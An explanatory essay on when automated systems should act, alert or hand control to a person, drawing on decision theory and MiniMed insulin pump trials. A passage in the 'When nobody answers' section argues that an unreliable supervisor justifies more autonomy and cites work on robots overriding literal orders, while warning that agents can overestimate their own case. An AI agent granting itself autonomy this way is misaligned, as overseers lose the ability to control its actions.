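# When an autonomous agent should act and when it should escalate: lessons from closed-loop medical devices

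## Acting, alerting and handing over, and the cost rule for choosing

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment in response. Examples include insulin pumps that follow a glucose sensor, anaesthesia machines that set the drug rate from brain-wave signals, and ventilators that set oxygen from blood saturation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them as "physiologic closed-loop controlled devices". Because they change treatment without waiting for a person, some of them hundreds of times a day, each needs rules for when to act, when to alert someone and when to hand back control.

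AI agents now also need rules for when to act and when to ask a person. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, with some freedom to choose its steps. It could ask a person before changing any file or placing any order. Medical device makers have had to write their rules down, test them on patients and defend them to a regulator, so their record is useful to anyone setting similar rules for an agent.

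### The loop

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a nonbinding guidance document, divides a closed-loop device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator, and the patient links the actuator back to the sensor.

```
  target                                               disturbance
    |                                                       |
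    v                                                       v
+-----------+   command    +----------+   treatment    +---------+
| Algorithm | -----------> | Actuator | -------------> | Patient |
+-----------+              +----------+                +---------+
    ^                                                       |
    |   reading            +----------+   body variable     |
    +--------------------- |  Sensor  | <-------------------+
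                           +----------+
```

The algorithm compares the sensor's reading with a target and sends a command to the actuator, which might be an infusion pump or a gas blender. The actuator delivers the treatment, the body responds, and the sensor measures the response. A disturbance is anything else that changes the variable being controlled, such as a second drug or a change of posture. The algorithm relies only on the reading, which is often an indirect measure of that variable. For example, a device that controls a newborn's arterial oxygen usually relies on a pulse oximeter, which estimates oxygen saturation from outside the body.

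In automated insulin delivery, the sensor is a continuous glucose monitor, a small probe under the skin that estimates blood glucose every few minutes. If the estimate rises well above the target after lunch, the algorithm calculates how much extra insulin should bring it down, allowing for insulin already in the body that has yet to take effect, and the pump delivers it. The calculation repeats with each new estimate. Lunch is the disturbance in this example. Nothing in the loop measures food, so unless the wearer enters the meal, it shows up only as rising glucose. A falsely high reading is more dangerous because the pump then delivers insulin that the wearer doesn't need and nobody can remove, and the wearer's glucose may fall dangerously low.

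### From acting alone to handing over

Suppose the latest reading looks doubtful because it has jumped further in five minutes than glucose normally does. The device could *act*, delivering the dose without waiting for anyone. It could act and report, delivering the dose and showing the wearer an *alert*, which is a message that tells a person something while the system keeps working. It could ask for a check, holding the dose until the wearer pricks a finger and enters a blood-glucose value. This is one form of *escalation*, in which a system passes a decision to a person, or asks for information, before going on. The device could also fall back to a fixed, cautious rate of insulin that does not depend on the sensor. Or it could end automatic control and leave the wearer to dose by hand, which is a *handover*.

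An alert differs from an escalation in that the system doesn't wait for a person to respond, and the wording of the message doesn't reliably show which it is. If a pump displays "Check your glucose" but keeps dosing on the doubtful reading, the message is only an alert. An agent that tells its user it is about to delete some files, then deletes them a second later, has also only alerted the user.

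The FDA defines a *fallback mode* as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor has become disconnected notifies the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined level, without adjusting it to measurements. It is more useful to define a fallback mode slightly more widely, as the restricted, predetermined behaviour a device adopts when it can no longer control safely, because some disturbances in the patient can make automatic control unsafe even when every part is working. Fallback and handover often occur together, because people need time to take over and the device must do something in the meantime.

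The FDA guidance also defines *entrance criteria* and *exit criteria* as information, although the terms sound like numerical cut-offs. Entrance criteria are the information the device needs about the patient, itself and its surroundings before automatic control begins. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user as automatic control ends, such as how much drug it has delivered and why it is stopping.

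### The cost rule

The best response depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and on what the mistakes cost. The simplest version of the problem has two options, act or escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses this version to grade the escalation decisions of language models. Let p be the probability that the system's planned action is right. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong act, with a right act costing nothing, and let c_l be the cost of asking, which is mostly the time and attention of the person who answers (the l stands for labour).

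Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. Asking costs c_l whatever p is. Asking is therefore the cheaper option when

c_l < (1 − p)c_w,

and rearranging gives the rule: escalate when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the *escalation threshold*. If a wrong act costs 100 and asking costs 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. A system that is 97% likely to be right should act, because the expected cost of acting is 3, which is less than the cost of asking. At 90%, the expected cost of acting is 10, so the system should ask.

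Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in money, minutes or any other common unit. The threshold is 0.75 when an error costs four times as much as a question, and 0.999 when it costs a thousand times as much. If a question costs as much as an error, the system should never ask.

The hard part of applying the rule is estimating the two costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat both as known and fixed, which they list as a limitation of their work. The cost of asking, in particular, is unlikely to stay fixed. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If one in twenty fell below the threshold, the wearer would get about 14 requests a day, some of them at night, and the fourteenth would surely have a higher cost than the first.

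### The reject option and learning to defer

The rule is decades older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Worn print and electrical noise corrupt the characters. The designer weights the consequences of each decision, and the best machine minimises the expected loss. Chow also considered how a machine that may reject some characters can make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

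This became known as the reject option. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if deferring has a constant cost c, a model should predict only when it is at least 1 − c confident. Their c is the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, c_l/c_w, so this is the same threshold.

Chow's rule gives rejection a constant cost without specifying what happens to the rejected character. Presumably a clerk reads it, and the calculation assumes that the clerk never misreads. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) makes this assumption explicit by describing Chow's rule as the special case in which the next predictor is always right.

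Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. Their model can either predict or pass the case to an outside decision-maker, whose errors count towards the same total as the model's own. They prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the rarer kind that lacks pigment. Under the reject option, the model should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

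Mozannar and Sontag's general rule is that, if consultation itself carries no penalty, a system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on that particular case. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to defer, because the person may be even less likely to be right. They also explain why training a model first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. A model of limited capacity will use some of that capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway, whereas joint training lets it concentrate on the rest.

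### What the rule takes for granted

The threshold of 0.95 is correct only if the system's confidence is calibrated and a person answers the request correctly and in time. Each of these conditions fails in practice, and some failures raise the correct threshold while others lower it.

*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. A system that overstates its chances of being right by four points and uses a threshold of 0.95 actually acts on anything above 0.91. It would act on a case with a true probability of 0.92, at an expected cost of 8, when asking would have cost 5. Errors this small are hard to detect. If a system's true success rate is 95%, chance alone moves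 the rate observed in 100 cases by about two points, so a test of that size can barely distinguish 0.93 from 0.97.

Real errors are also seldom a constant bias. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of pattern recognition on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. By analogy, an agent might need one threshold for sending emails and another for changing a database. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* had already described LookOut, a calendar assistant that did nothing, asked, or went ahead depending on its estimate of how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. Badly calibrated estimates would have led LookOut to choose the wrong response for some requests.

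An agent that hands over a decision may get no answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, ran into this problem with software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. An assistant that emailed a decision to its user could not tell whether the user had read the message, or even knew there was a decision to make. In their first design, the assistant chose once, either deciding alone or asking the user and waiting. They report that this failed dramatically, and they replaced it with planned sequences of moves. For example, an assistant might try to decide by itself, then postpone the meeting to buy time, and then ask.

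Delay does harm even when the answer eventually comes. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available in any period only with some probability and answers at most one question at a time. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, because the wait then delays it less. The best question to answer first depends on all the questions in the queue. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. A late answer may also be worse. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that human workers could make up for what the AI couldn't do, but helped much less once the customer was upset.

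The threshold for acting should also be lower if the person might be wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one, which is right with probability q. In the notation used here, and leaving out the term for the small model's remaining computation, the threshold is q − c_l/c_w. With the values above, a helper who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85.

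People also get tired, so q changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly read as clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. For cancer-free scans, using those figures for q lowers the threshold from about 0.78 to 0.67. Mou and colleagues train a deferral rule that follows the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. In simulations, it outperformed rules that ignore time. Its built-in limitation is that it gets data on the expert only from the cases it defers.

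### When nobody answers

It is easy to add the unanswered request to the basic rule. The extension below is original arithmetic and not a published result. Let r be the probability that the person responds in time, and h the harm that follows when nobody does, because the patient goes untreated, say, or the task stalls. Assume for the moment that a person who responds is right. Asking then costs c_l every time and h in a share 1 − r of cases, so the system should escalate when

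p < 1 − (c_l + (1 − r)h)/c_w.

If c_w is still 100 and c_l is still 5, but the person responds in time only 60% of the time and an unanswered request does harm of 20, the expected cost of asking is 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 13. The threshold then falls from 0.95 to 0.87. The table varies the response rate and the harm from an unanswered request.

| Chance of a timely response (r) | Harm if nobody responds (h) | Expected cost of asking | Escalation threshold |
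|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | any | 5 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 7 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 13 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 21 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 29 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 7 | 0.93 |

If the person who responds is right only nine times in ten, the cost of asking rises by another 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6, and the threshold in the worked example drops again, to 0.81.

An unreliable supervisor can justify more autonomy, because a request that may go unanswered offers less protection than one that somebody will deal with, and it still has a cost. In experiments by Scerri and colleagues, the agent likewise made more decisions alone as the cost of transferring control rose. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reach a related conclusion about orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They show that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on the person's inferred preferences can always do better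 than one that follows the literal order. They also examine how the robot's performance degrades when its model of the person is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

The same caution applies to agents. An agent that underestimates r, or estimates it from a few slow replies, will give itself too much autonomy, so it is better for whoever runs the system to measure r than for the agent to guess it. The extra autonomy is also a poor substitute for a supervisor who answers. When p = 0.90, the system asks a reliable supervisor at a cost of 5. If the supervisor is unreliable, asking costs 13, so the system acts instead, at an expected cost of 10. That is the better option available, but it is still twice the cost of asking a reliable supervisor. The adjustment matters little for very high-cost errors, since with c_w at 1,000 the same unreliable supervisor lowers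 the threshold only from 0.995 to 0.987.

The other remedy is to lower h. Cutting it from 20 to 5 brings the threshold back to 0.93, just as raising the response rate from 60% to 90% would, and a designer can often improve a fallback more easily than the habits of the person on call. At p = 0.90 the system would then go back to asking. In Horvitz's LookOut, h was close to zero because if the user ignored its question, the assistant waited a little, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, and the user could still open the calendar by hand. In medical devices h is rarely that low, because it tends to grow with the wait. If an insulin pump stops dosing until the wearer has done a finger-prick test, the pause may do little harm in twenty minutes but a good deal by morning.

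## The MiniMed insulin pumps, which stop and ask for a check

In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes it as the first commercial closed-loop insulin system. The FDA extended the approval to children aged 7 to 13 in 2018. *Real-World Minimed™ 670G System Use and Glycemic Outcomes* (Vigersky, Stone and colleagues) puts the number of users in the United States at more than 180,000.

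In Auto Mode, the pump recalculates the wearer's basal (background) insulin every five minutes, aiming for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. Wearers still have to count the carbohydrate in each meal and order a larger dose, called a bolus, to cover it. The usual goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and trials report the share of time spent there as "time in range".

When a check fails, the 670G keeps delivering insulin but stops using the sensor to set the dose. It switches to Safe Basal, a constant rate calculated from the wearer's past insulin use, and asks the wearer to act, usually by pricking a finger and entering the result. If the wearer resolves the problem within 90 minutes, Auto Mode resumes. Otherwise the pump enters Manual Mode, in which it delivers basal rates that the wearer or a clinician programmed in advance and leaves every other dose to the wearer. The request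 is an escalation, and the switch to Manual Mode is a handover. Safe Basal covers the time between them, so leaving the request unanswered for an hour does limited harm.

The pump alerts the wearer when it needs a blood-glucose entry. The alert is on by default, but a wearer who turns it off has to notice instead that the shield on the pump's screen has changed to a white outline.

### What each rule detects

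Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a support page for the 670G, lists five conditions that trigger the fallback. It doesn't give the reasoning behind them, but most of it is easy to reconstruct.

One condition that triggers a check is 2.5 hours at the minimum delivery rate. When the sensor reads low, the algorithm cuts insulin, glucose normally rises, and the rate goes back up. If the pump is still at the minimum after 2.5 hours, a fingerstick shows whether the wearer really needs very little insulin, perhaps after a long bike ride, or the sensor is reading too low. If the sensor is wrong, the wearer's true glucose could be climbing while the pump withholds the insulin that would bring it down.

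Another trigger is four hours at the maximum delivery rate, when the insulin isn't having the effect the algorithm predicts. The wearer may have eaten without entering the meal in the pump, or be ill, or the tube that carries the insulin may have come loose. The worst possibility is a falsely high sensor reading. A fingerstick reveals that error but not a loose tube.

Both time limits rely on the algorithm's own output. A single reading of 190 mg/dL doesn't show whether it is accurate, but four hours at maximum delivery without the expected fall in glucose is evidence that something is wrong, even if it doesn't show the cause. The 670G's published rules include no estimate of p, the probability of being right, but time at a delivery limit is a rough substitute. The stakes also rise with that time, because the amount of insulin given or withheld based on unchecked readings grows every hour.

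The pump also enters Safe Basal if its own checks suggest that the sensor is under-reading, if a fingerstick differs from the current sensor value by 35% or more, or if no sensor data has arrived for more than five minutes. With the sensor at 200 mg/dL, a meter reading of 130 would trigger the 35% rule and a reading of 140 would not. That margin is wide compared with the sensor's ordinary error, which averaged 11.9% against blood samples in the children's trial described below. The five-minute rule is much stricter. The sensor reports about every five minutes, so one or two lost transmissions would trigger it.

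According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a blocked insulin flow or a high-glucose alarm ends automatic control without the 90-minute wait. In the children's trial, the fixed high-glucose limits were 300 mg/dL for one hour and 250 mg/dL for three hours. Glucose that stays this high despite automatic dosing suggests that insulin isn't reaching the body or that the wearer needs far more than Auto Mode is allowed to give. In either case, a person has to step in.

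The sensor also needed routine calibration, so the wearer had to enter fingerstick readings that the system used to correct the sensor's own. Boughton and Hovorka report that the 670G required about four to six fingersticks a day. These requests came on a schedule, whether or not anything looked wrong, and missing one could also end Auto Mode.

### How often the 670G handed back control

In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months, after a two-week run-in without Auto Mode. Auto Mode ended 5.8 times a week per child, mostly after prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. Even so, the median child spent 81% of the time in Auto Mode, and average time in range rose from 56.2% to 65.0%. No child had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or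 diabetic ketoacidosis (acid build-up from a serious lack of insulin) while using Auto Mode. The trial had no control group, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic. It also required an adult to be with each child at night, so exits may well be more frequent in ordinary homes.

The number of exits also understates the demands on the family, because a child who answered every request within 90 minutes would have had few exits but many fingersticks.

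Exits from Auto Mode became less frequent with practice. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of 30 children aged 7 to 18, all new to pumps, at a single hospital in Qatar. Exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first fortnight to 4.2 in the third month, and calibrations fell from 4.3 to 3.4 a day. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, which describes the same programme after a year, reports that exits then stayed level. Four exits a week therefore seems to be about as low as the 670G's rules allowed, even for well-trained families who used Auto Mode nearly 90% of the time.

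### Why people stopped using it

For *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) enrolled 84 children and adults who started the pump at a clinic between May 2017 and May 2018. Boughton and Hovorka report in their review that one-third of users stopped using Auto Mode within a year. Lal and colleagues conclude that alarms and sensor calibration were a major concern for patients.

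Other estimates vary with the group studied and the definition of stopping. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review, finds that up to a third of users of a first-generation system stopped using the algorithm within three to six months. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly a fifth of first-time 670G users stopped, mainly because they had trouble meeting its technical demands. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, only 10 of 71 children stopped, but the average share of time in closed loop fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, a partial withdrawal that a count of people who quit would miss.

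Boughton and Hovorka report that people stopped because of sensor problems (including calibration), the number of alarms, and the effort of preventing exits from automated mode. The psychological review adds insurance and supply difficulties, discomfort from wearing the devices, and disappointment when glucose improved less than expected. Some people therefore stopped for reasons other than the pump's requests, but those requests were a large part of the workload.

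The burden may also have been heaviest for the people with the most to gain. The same review cites preliminary studies of a first-generation system in which people with a higher HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over the previous few months) went on to use the algorithm less. The review suggests that keeping the system running felt like more work to them. The high-glucose limits probably contributed, because people whose glucose is often above 250 mg/dL reach them more often. But the Australian study found no significant difference in HbA1c between the children who stopped and those who continued.

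The cost rule doesn't account for the fact that the person might switch the system off. In the children's trial, the gain in time in range was 8.8 percentage points. If a third of users quit and returned to their old glucose levels, the average gain across everyone who started would fall to roughly 5.9 points. A rule that looks cautious on each occasion can therefore leave the whole group with worse glucose control.

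### The 780G and the FLAIR trial

Medtronic designed its next algorithm, used in the MiniMed 780G, partly to reduce exits. The 780G can also deliver correction boluses by itself, as often as every five minutes, when glucose is high. With the 670G, the wearer had to start every bolus.

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the system in 157 people aged 14 to 75 over about three months. Participants had 1.2 exits a week and spent 94.9% of the time in closed loop. The three most common causes of exits were the wearer turning the automatic mode off (0.3 a week), a Safe Basal period running out for lack of a calibration (0.3), and one running out because the sensor had expired (0.2). High glucose was no longer among them. This trial, too, had no control group. All participants had used a pump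 for more than six months, and 82 of them had come from an earlier closed-loop system, so they were already past the difficult first weeks that Petrovski and colleagues recorded.

The randomised trial FLAIR avoids most of these problems. It enrolled 113 people aged 14 to 29, an age group that tends to have trouble controlling glucose. According to Cai's *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms*, half started on the 670G and half on the new algorithm, with the same pump and sensor, and they swapped after three months. Average time in range was 57% at the start, 63% on the 670G and 67% on the new algorithm, a difference of about an hour a day between the two algorithms. Participants spent 75% of the time in Auto Mode with the 670G and 86% with the new algorithm, which also produced fewer alerts and exits, according to Boughton and Hovorka. Time below 70 mg/dL was 2.1% on both.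 *Lived experience of advanced hybrid closed-loop versus hybrid closed-loop* reports that participants rated both the emotional and the practical burden of glucose monitoring as significantly lower with the new algorithm.

### Longer limits in the MiniMed Flex

The rules are looser still in the MiniMed Flex, a newer pump that the wearer controls from a phone. MiniMed's 2026 technical guide calls the automatic mode SmartGuard, but as in the 670G, the pump first asks for a check, then delivers insulin at a fixed basal rate, and then hands over control.

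| Rule | MiniMed 670G | MiniMed Flex |
|---|---|---|
| Time at minimum delivery before a request | 2.5 hours | 3 or 6 hours, depending on individual conditions |
| Time at maximum delivery before a request | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Sensor seems to read too low | Request | Request |
| Fingerstick differs from sensor by 35% or more | Request | Not listed |
| Time without sensor data before a request | More than 5 minutes | At least 30 minutes |
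| Longest period on the fixed basal rate | 90 minutes | 4 hours |
| Prolonged high glucose ends automatic control | Yes | Not listed |

The longer fixed-basal period matters most at night. Suppose that a wearer sleeps through every alert from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and that a fault is equally likely at any moment. With a 90-minute limit, the wearer wakes in time to respond only if the fault begins after 5:30 a.m., a 19% chance. A four-hour limit extends this to any fault that begins after 3 a.m., a 50% chance. In the notation of the previous section, the change raises r, the chance of a timely response, from 0.19 to 0.50 without waking the wearer.

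For up to four hours while it waits, the pump doesn't respond to rising glucose and gives no automatic corrections. Manual Mode isn't much better for someone who is asleep, because it also delivers a preset basal rate. MiniMed describes the Flex's fixed rate as an estimate that minimises the risk of low glucose while sensor values are unavailable.

The handover has also improved. A timer on the Flex's home screen shows how long remains before automatic control ends, and a checklist shows what the pump needs to continue. When a 670G left Auto Mode, a wearer who wanted the separate function that suspends insulin at low glucose had to turn it on in a menu. On the Flex, that function returns to the setting the wearer had chosen.

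Getting back into automatic control still takes some effort. The Flex requires a new fingerstick, a working sensor and no bolus in progress, among other things. If the wearer has suspended insulin by hand for four hours or more, the pump also needs five hours to update its record of the insulin still active in the body. The FDA guidance calls these requirements entrance criteria. Each exit requires the wearer to do at least one more fingerstick, which is another reason to avoid needless exits.

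### Why exits fell

Exits fell from about four to six a week on the 670G to about one on the 780G. Looser thresholds may explain the drop, but so may better sensors, fewer calibrations, stronger automatic dosing and more experienced users. The table compares the causes that Petrovski and colleagues recorded with those in the 780G trial. Carlson and colleagues name only the three most common causes, so some of the 780G figures are limits calculated from the total.

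| Exits per person per week | 670G, first two weeks | 670G, third month | 780G trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| High glucose or maximum delivery | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 at most |
| Everything else | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 at least |
| Total | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Exits halved between the first two columns, although the pump's rules and sensor stayed the same. Families learned to calibrate on time. Clinicians also increased the insulin dose per gram of carbohydrate, which probably prevented some of the high-glucose exits. Anyone who compares new 670G users with experienced 780G users will mistake some of the effect of this learning for an improvement in the pump.

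Exits fell by a further 3.0 a week between the third month on the 670G and the 780G trial. Missed calibrations account for 1.0 of that drop, and high glucose and maximum delivery for between 1.3 and 1.7. These figures compare children in Qatar with mostly adult Americans, so they show rough proportions at best.

A better sensor explains little of the drop, because the 780G trial used the same sensor model as the 670G, the Guardian Sensor 3. Exits also didn't fall only because people had fewer fingersticks to do. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users, reports that people still took 3.4 meter readings a day, the same as the number of daily calibrations in the third month of the Qatar study. They had 0.9 exits a week, more than half of them by choice. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) reports that real-world users of the 670G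 spent 63% to 90% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 90% to 99% for a group of later systems. Some of the later systems use factory-calibrated sensors, but the 780G reached the same range with a sensor that needed fingersticks.

That leaves the software, and FLAIR confirms that new software on the same hardware was enough to reduce exits. It can't separate the effects of looser limits and stronger dosing, because the new algorithm brought both fewer exits and automatic corrections. Time above 250 mg/dL differed only slightly, at 4.6% for users in the 780G trial and 5.5% for the children in Qatar, yet high-glucose exits fell from 1.2 a week in the third month to 0.2 at most. Automatic corrections may have cut long episodes short before they reached a limit, without much effect on total time. Still, a fall that large is hard to explain unless Medtronic also relaxed or removed the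 high-glucose exit, and the Flex guide no longer lists one. The most likely explanation is that changed rules caused much of the drop in exits and automatic corrections caused some of the rest, but no trial has varied the limits alone.

The rate of rare harms under the looser rules is also uncertain. Carlson and colleagues recorded no severe hypoglycaemia and no ketoacidosis in 14,134 days (about 39 person-years) of use with automatic corrections. By the usual statistical rule for zero events, the true rate of either could still be as high as 8 per 100 people a year. FLAIR recorded one severe hypoglycaemic event on the newer algorithm and none on the 670G, which is too few to show a difference. A trial would need thousands of users to detect the few emergencies that a fingerstick would have prevented.

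## Insulin systems that act first and report afterwards

MiniMed pumps request a fingerstick when a reading is doubtful, but when glucose is low or heading that way, they stop delivering insulin at once and notify the wearer afterwards, if at all. This feature, called low-glucose suspension, is older than automatic dosing. Templer (2022), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, calls it the simplest form of closed loop and dates the first commercial version to 2009, seven years before the 670G.

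### Why pumps stop insulin more freely than they add it

According to Templer, rapid-acting insulin starts to work 10 to 15 minutes after it enters the tissue under the skin, peaks after 40 to 60 minutes and can last four to six hours. A pump that has given too much can only stop giving more. An overdose at midnight can therefore make glucose dangerously low before one o'clock, while the wearer is asleep and unlikely to notice the symptoms or eat something. Too little insulin does harm more slowly, because glucose rises over an hour or two and a later dose brings it down again. The serious danger is a long interruption in insulin delivery, which can lead to ketoacidosis.

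The cost rule treats a needless pause and a needless dose very differently. If a needless half-hour pause is no worse for the wearer than being woken up, asking is never worthwhile, and the pump should just pause. If a needless dose is a hundred times as bad as being woken, the escalation threshold is 0.99, and few glucose forecasts are that reliable. A pump that followed the rule would wake its wearer before almost every correction. Designers have mostly avoided this by making the dose smaller. A small enough dose does little harm even when it is wrong, so the pump can give it on much weaker evidence.

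The settings of the MiniMed Flex show the same asymmetry. The wearer can turn off automatic correction boluses. In Manual Mode the wearer can also turn off both suspension features, but the pump will still stop insulin if the sensor reads 54 mg/dL or lower. In automatic mode, the target for background insulin is 100 mg/dL by default, while the target for correction boluses, which deliver more insulin at once, is 120.

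### One night on the MiniMed Flex

In automatic mode, the Flex's dosing algorithm decides when to stop insulin. In Manual Mode, a separate feature does so, using a "suspend limit" that the wearer sets between 55 and 90 mg/dL. With a limit of 60, the rules in MiniMed's guide work out as follows:

- Insulin stops when glucose is at or below 130 and the pump predicts 80 or less within about 30 minutes.
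- It restarts after at least 30 minutes if glucose is at least 80 and the pump predicts more than 100 within the next 30 minutes.
- It restarts after two hours in any case.

Suppose that at 1 a.m. the wearer is asleep, with glucose at 125 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute. At this rate, glucose will reach 80 by 1:30, so the pump stops insulin. It has to stop while glucose is still normal because the insulin it delivered before 1 a.m. is still working. The alert for this kind of suspension is off by default, so it doesn't wake the wearer.

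On most nights, the fall should then slow. Say glucose stops falling at 85 and by 1:50 is back to 90 and rising by 0.5 a minute. The pump predicts 105 for 2:20 and restarts insulin. The wearer has missed 50 minutes of background insulin without knowing it. The pump can't suspend again for the next 30 minutes.

On a worse night, glucose keeps falling and reaches 60 at about 1:45. The system then sounds an alert regardless of the wearer's settings. If glucose stays at or below 60 and nobody responds for ten minutes, the app displays a message telling whoever finds it to call for emergency help. At 3 a.m., when the two hours are up, the pump restarts background insulin, even if glucose is still below 60, and sounds another alert. What the pump may do next depends on whether anyone responds.

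| Response after insulin restarts at 3 a.m. | When the pump can suspend again |
|---|---|
| By 3:30 | 3:30 |
| Between 3:30 and 7:00 | As soon as someone responds |
| None by 7:00 | 7:00 |

If nobody answers, the pump can't suspend insulin again for four hours. It could repeat this cycle of two hours off and four hours on, so in the long run an unattended wearer goes without background insulin for at most a third of the time.

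The guide says the lockout is meant to prevent prolonged suspension. This makes sense if the sensor is reading falsely low, because without it the pump could withhold nearly all background insulin until morning. But the wearer may also have failed to answer the alert because the reading is right and low glucose has made them unconscious. The pump would then deliver insulin for four hours to someone who urgently needs delivery to stop. The pump can't distinguish these two cases from the sensor reading and the lack of a response alone. A person who answers the alert can do so with a fingerstick, which is presumably why answering ends the lockout early.

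### The ASPIRE trial

The best evidence on what happens when a pump restarts insulin after two hours comes from the ASPIRE In-Home trial of Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, an older, simpler device that made no predictions. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff et al., 2013) reports the trial. The Veo stopped insulin for up to two hours once the sensor reading fell to a threshold, which the researchers first set at 70 mg/dL.

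The researchers recruited 247 people aged 16 to 70 with type 1 diabetes, all of whom had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. For three months, 121 of them used a pump with the suspension feature, and 126 used a sensor and pump without it. An episode counted if glucose stayed at or below 65 mg/dL for more than 20 minutes between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and the wearer did nothing with the pump.

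The suspension group had 1.5 episodes a week and the control group had 2.2. The suspension group's episodes were also milder. Their average area under the curve, which combines depth and duration, was 37.5% smaller. Multiplying the two results suggests that suspension cut total exposure to low glucose at night by more than half. Suspension did not raise average glucose over the three months, since HbA1c barely changed in either group.

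Four people had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and all four were in the control group. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because if suspension made no difference, all four would still be in the control group about 7% of the time.

Most suspensions were brief. At night, 43% lasted less than five minutes, probably because the alert woke the wearer, who restarted the insulin. About 20% ran for the full two hours, and the researchers had sensor data for 1,438 of these.

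| Sensor glucose | When insulin restarted | Two hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93 mg/dL | 169 mg/dL |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Above 200 mg/dL | 2.2% | 26.0% |

In a third of cases, the pump restarted insulin while glucose was still low. Two hours later, only 3.9% of readings were below 70 mg/dL, and high glucose was more common. Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis, and large amounts of ketones, the acids that cause it, appeared in 0.2% of morning urine tests in both groups. The suspension group had three episodes of severe high glucose with ketones and the control group had none, but the researchers traced these episodes to faulty infusion sets.

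These figures support the two-hour limit better than the four-hour lockout. The researchers don't know how many people ate during those four hours, and eating would make the restart look safer than it was. On about 56 nights (3.9% of 1,438), glucose was low two hours after insulin restarted. If nobody had answered, a pump with the Flex's lockout could not have stopped insulin again on those nights. Such nights would probably be rarer on a Flex, which stops insulin earlier. Medtronic paid for the trial and employed three of its authors.

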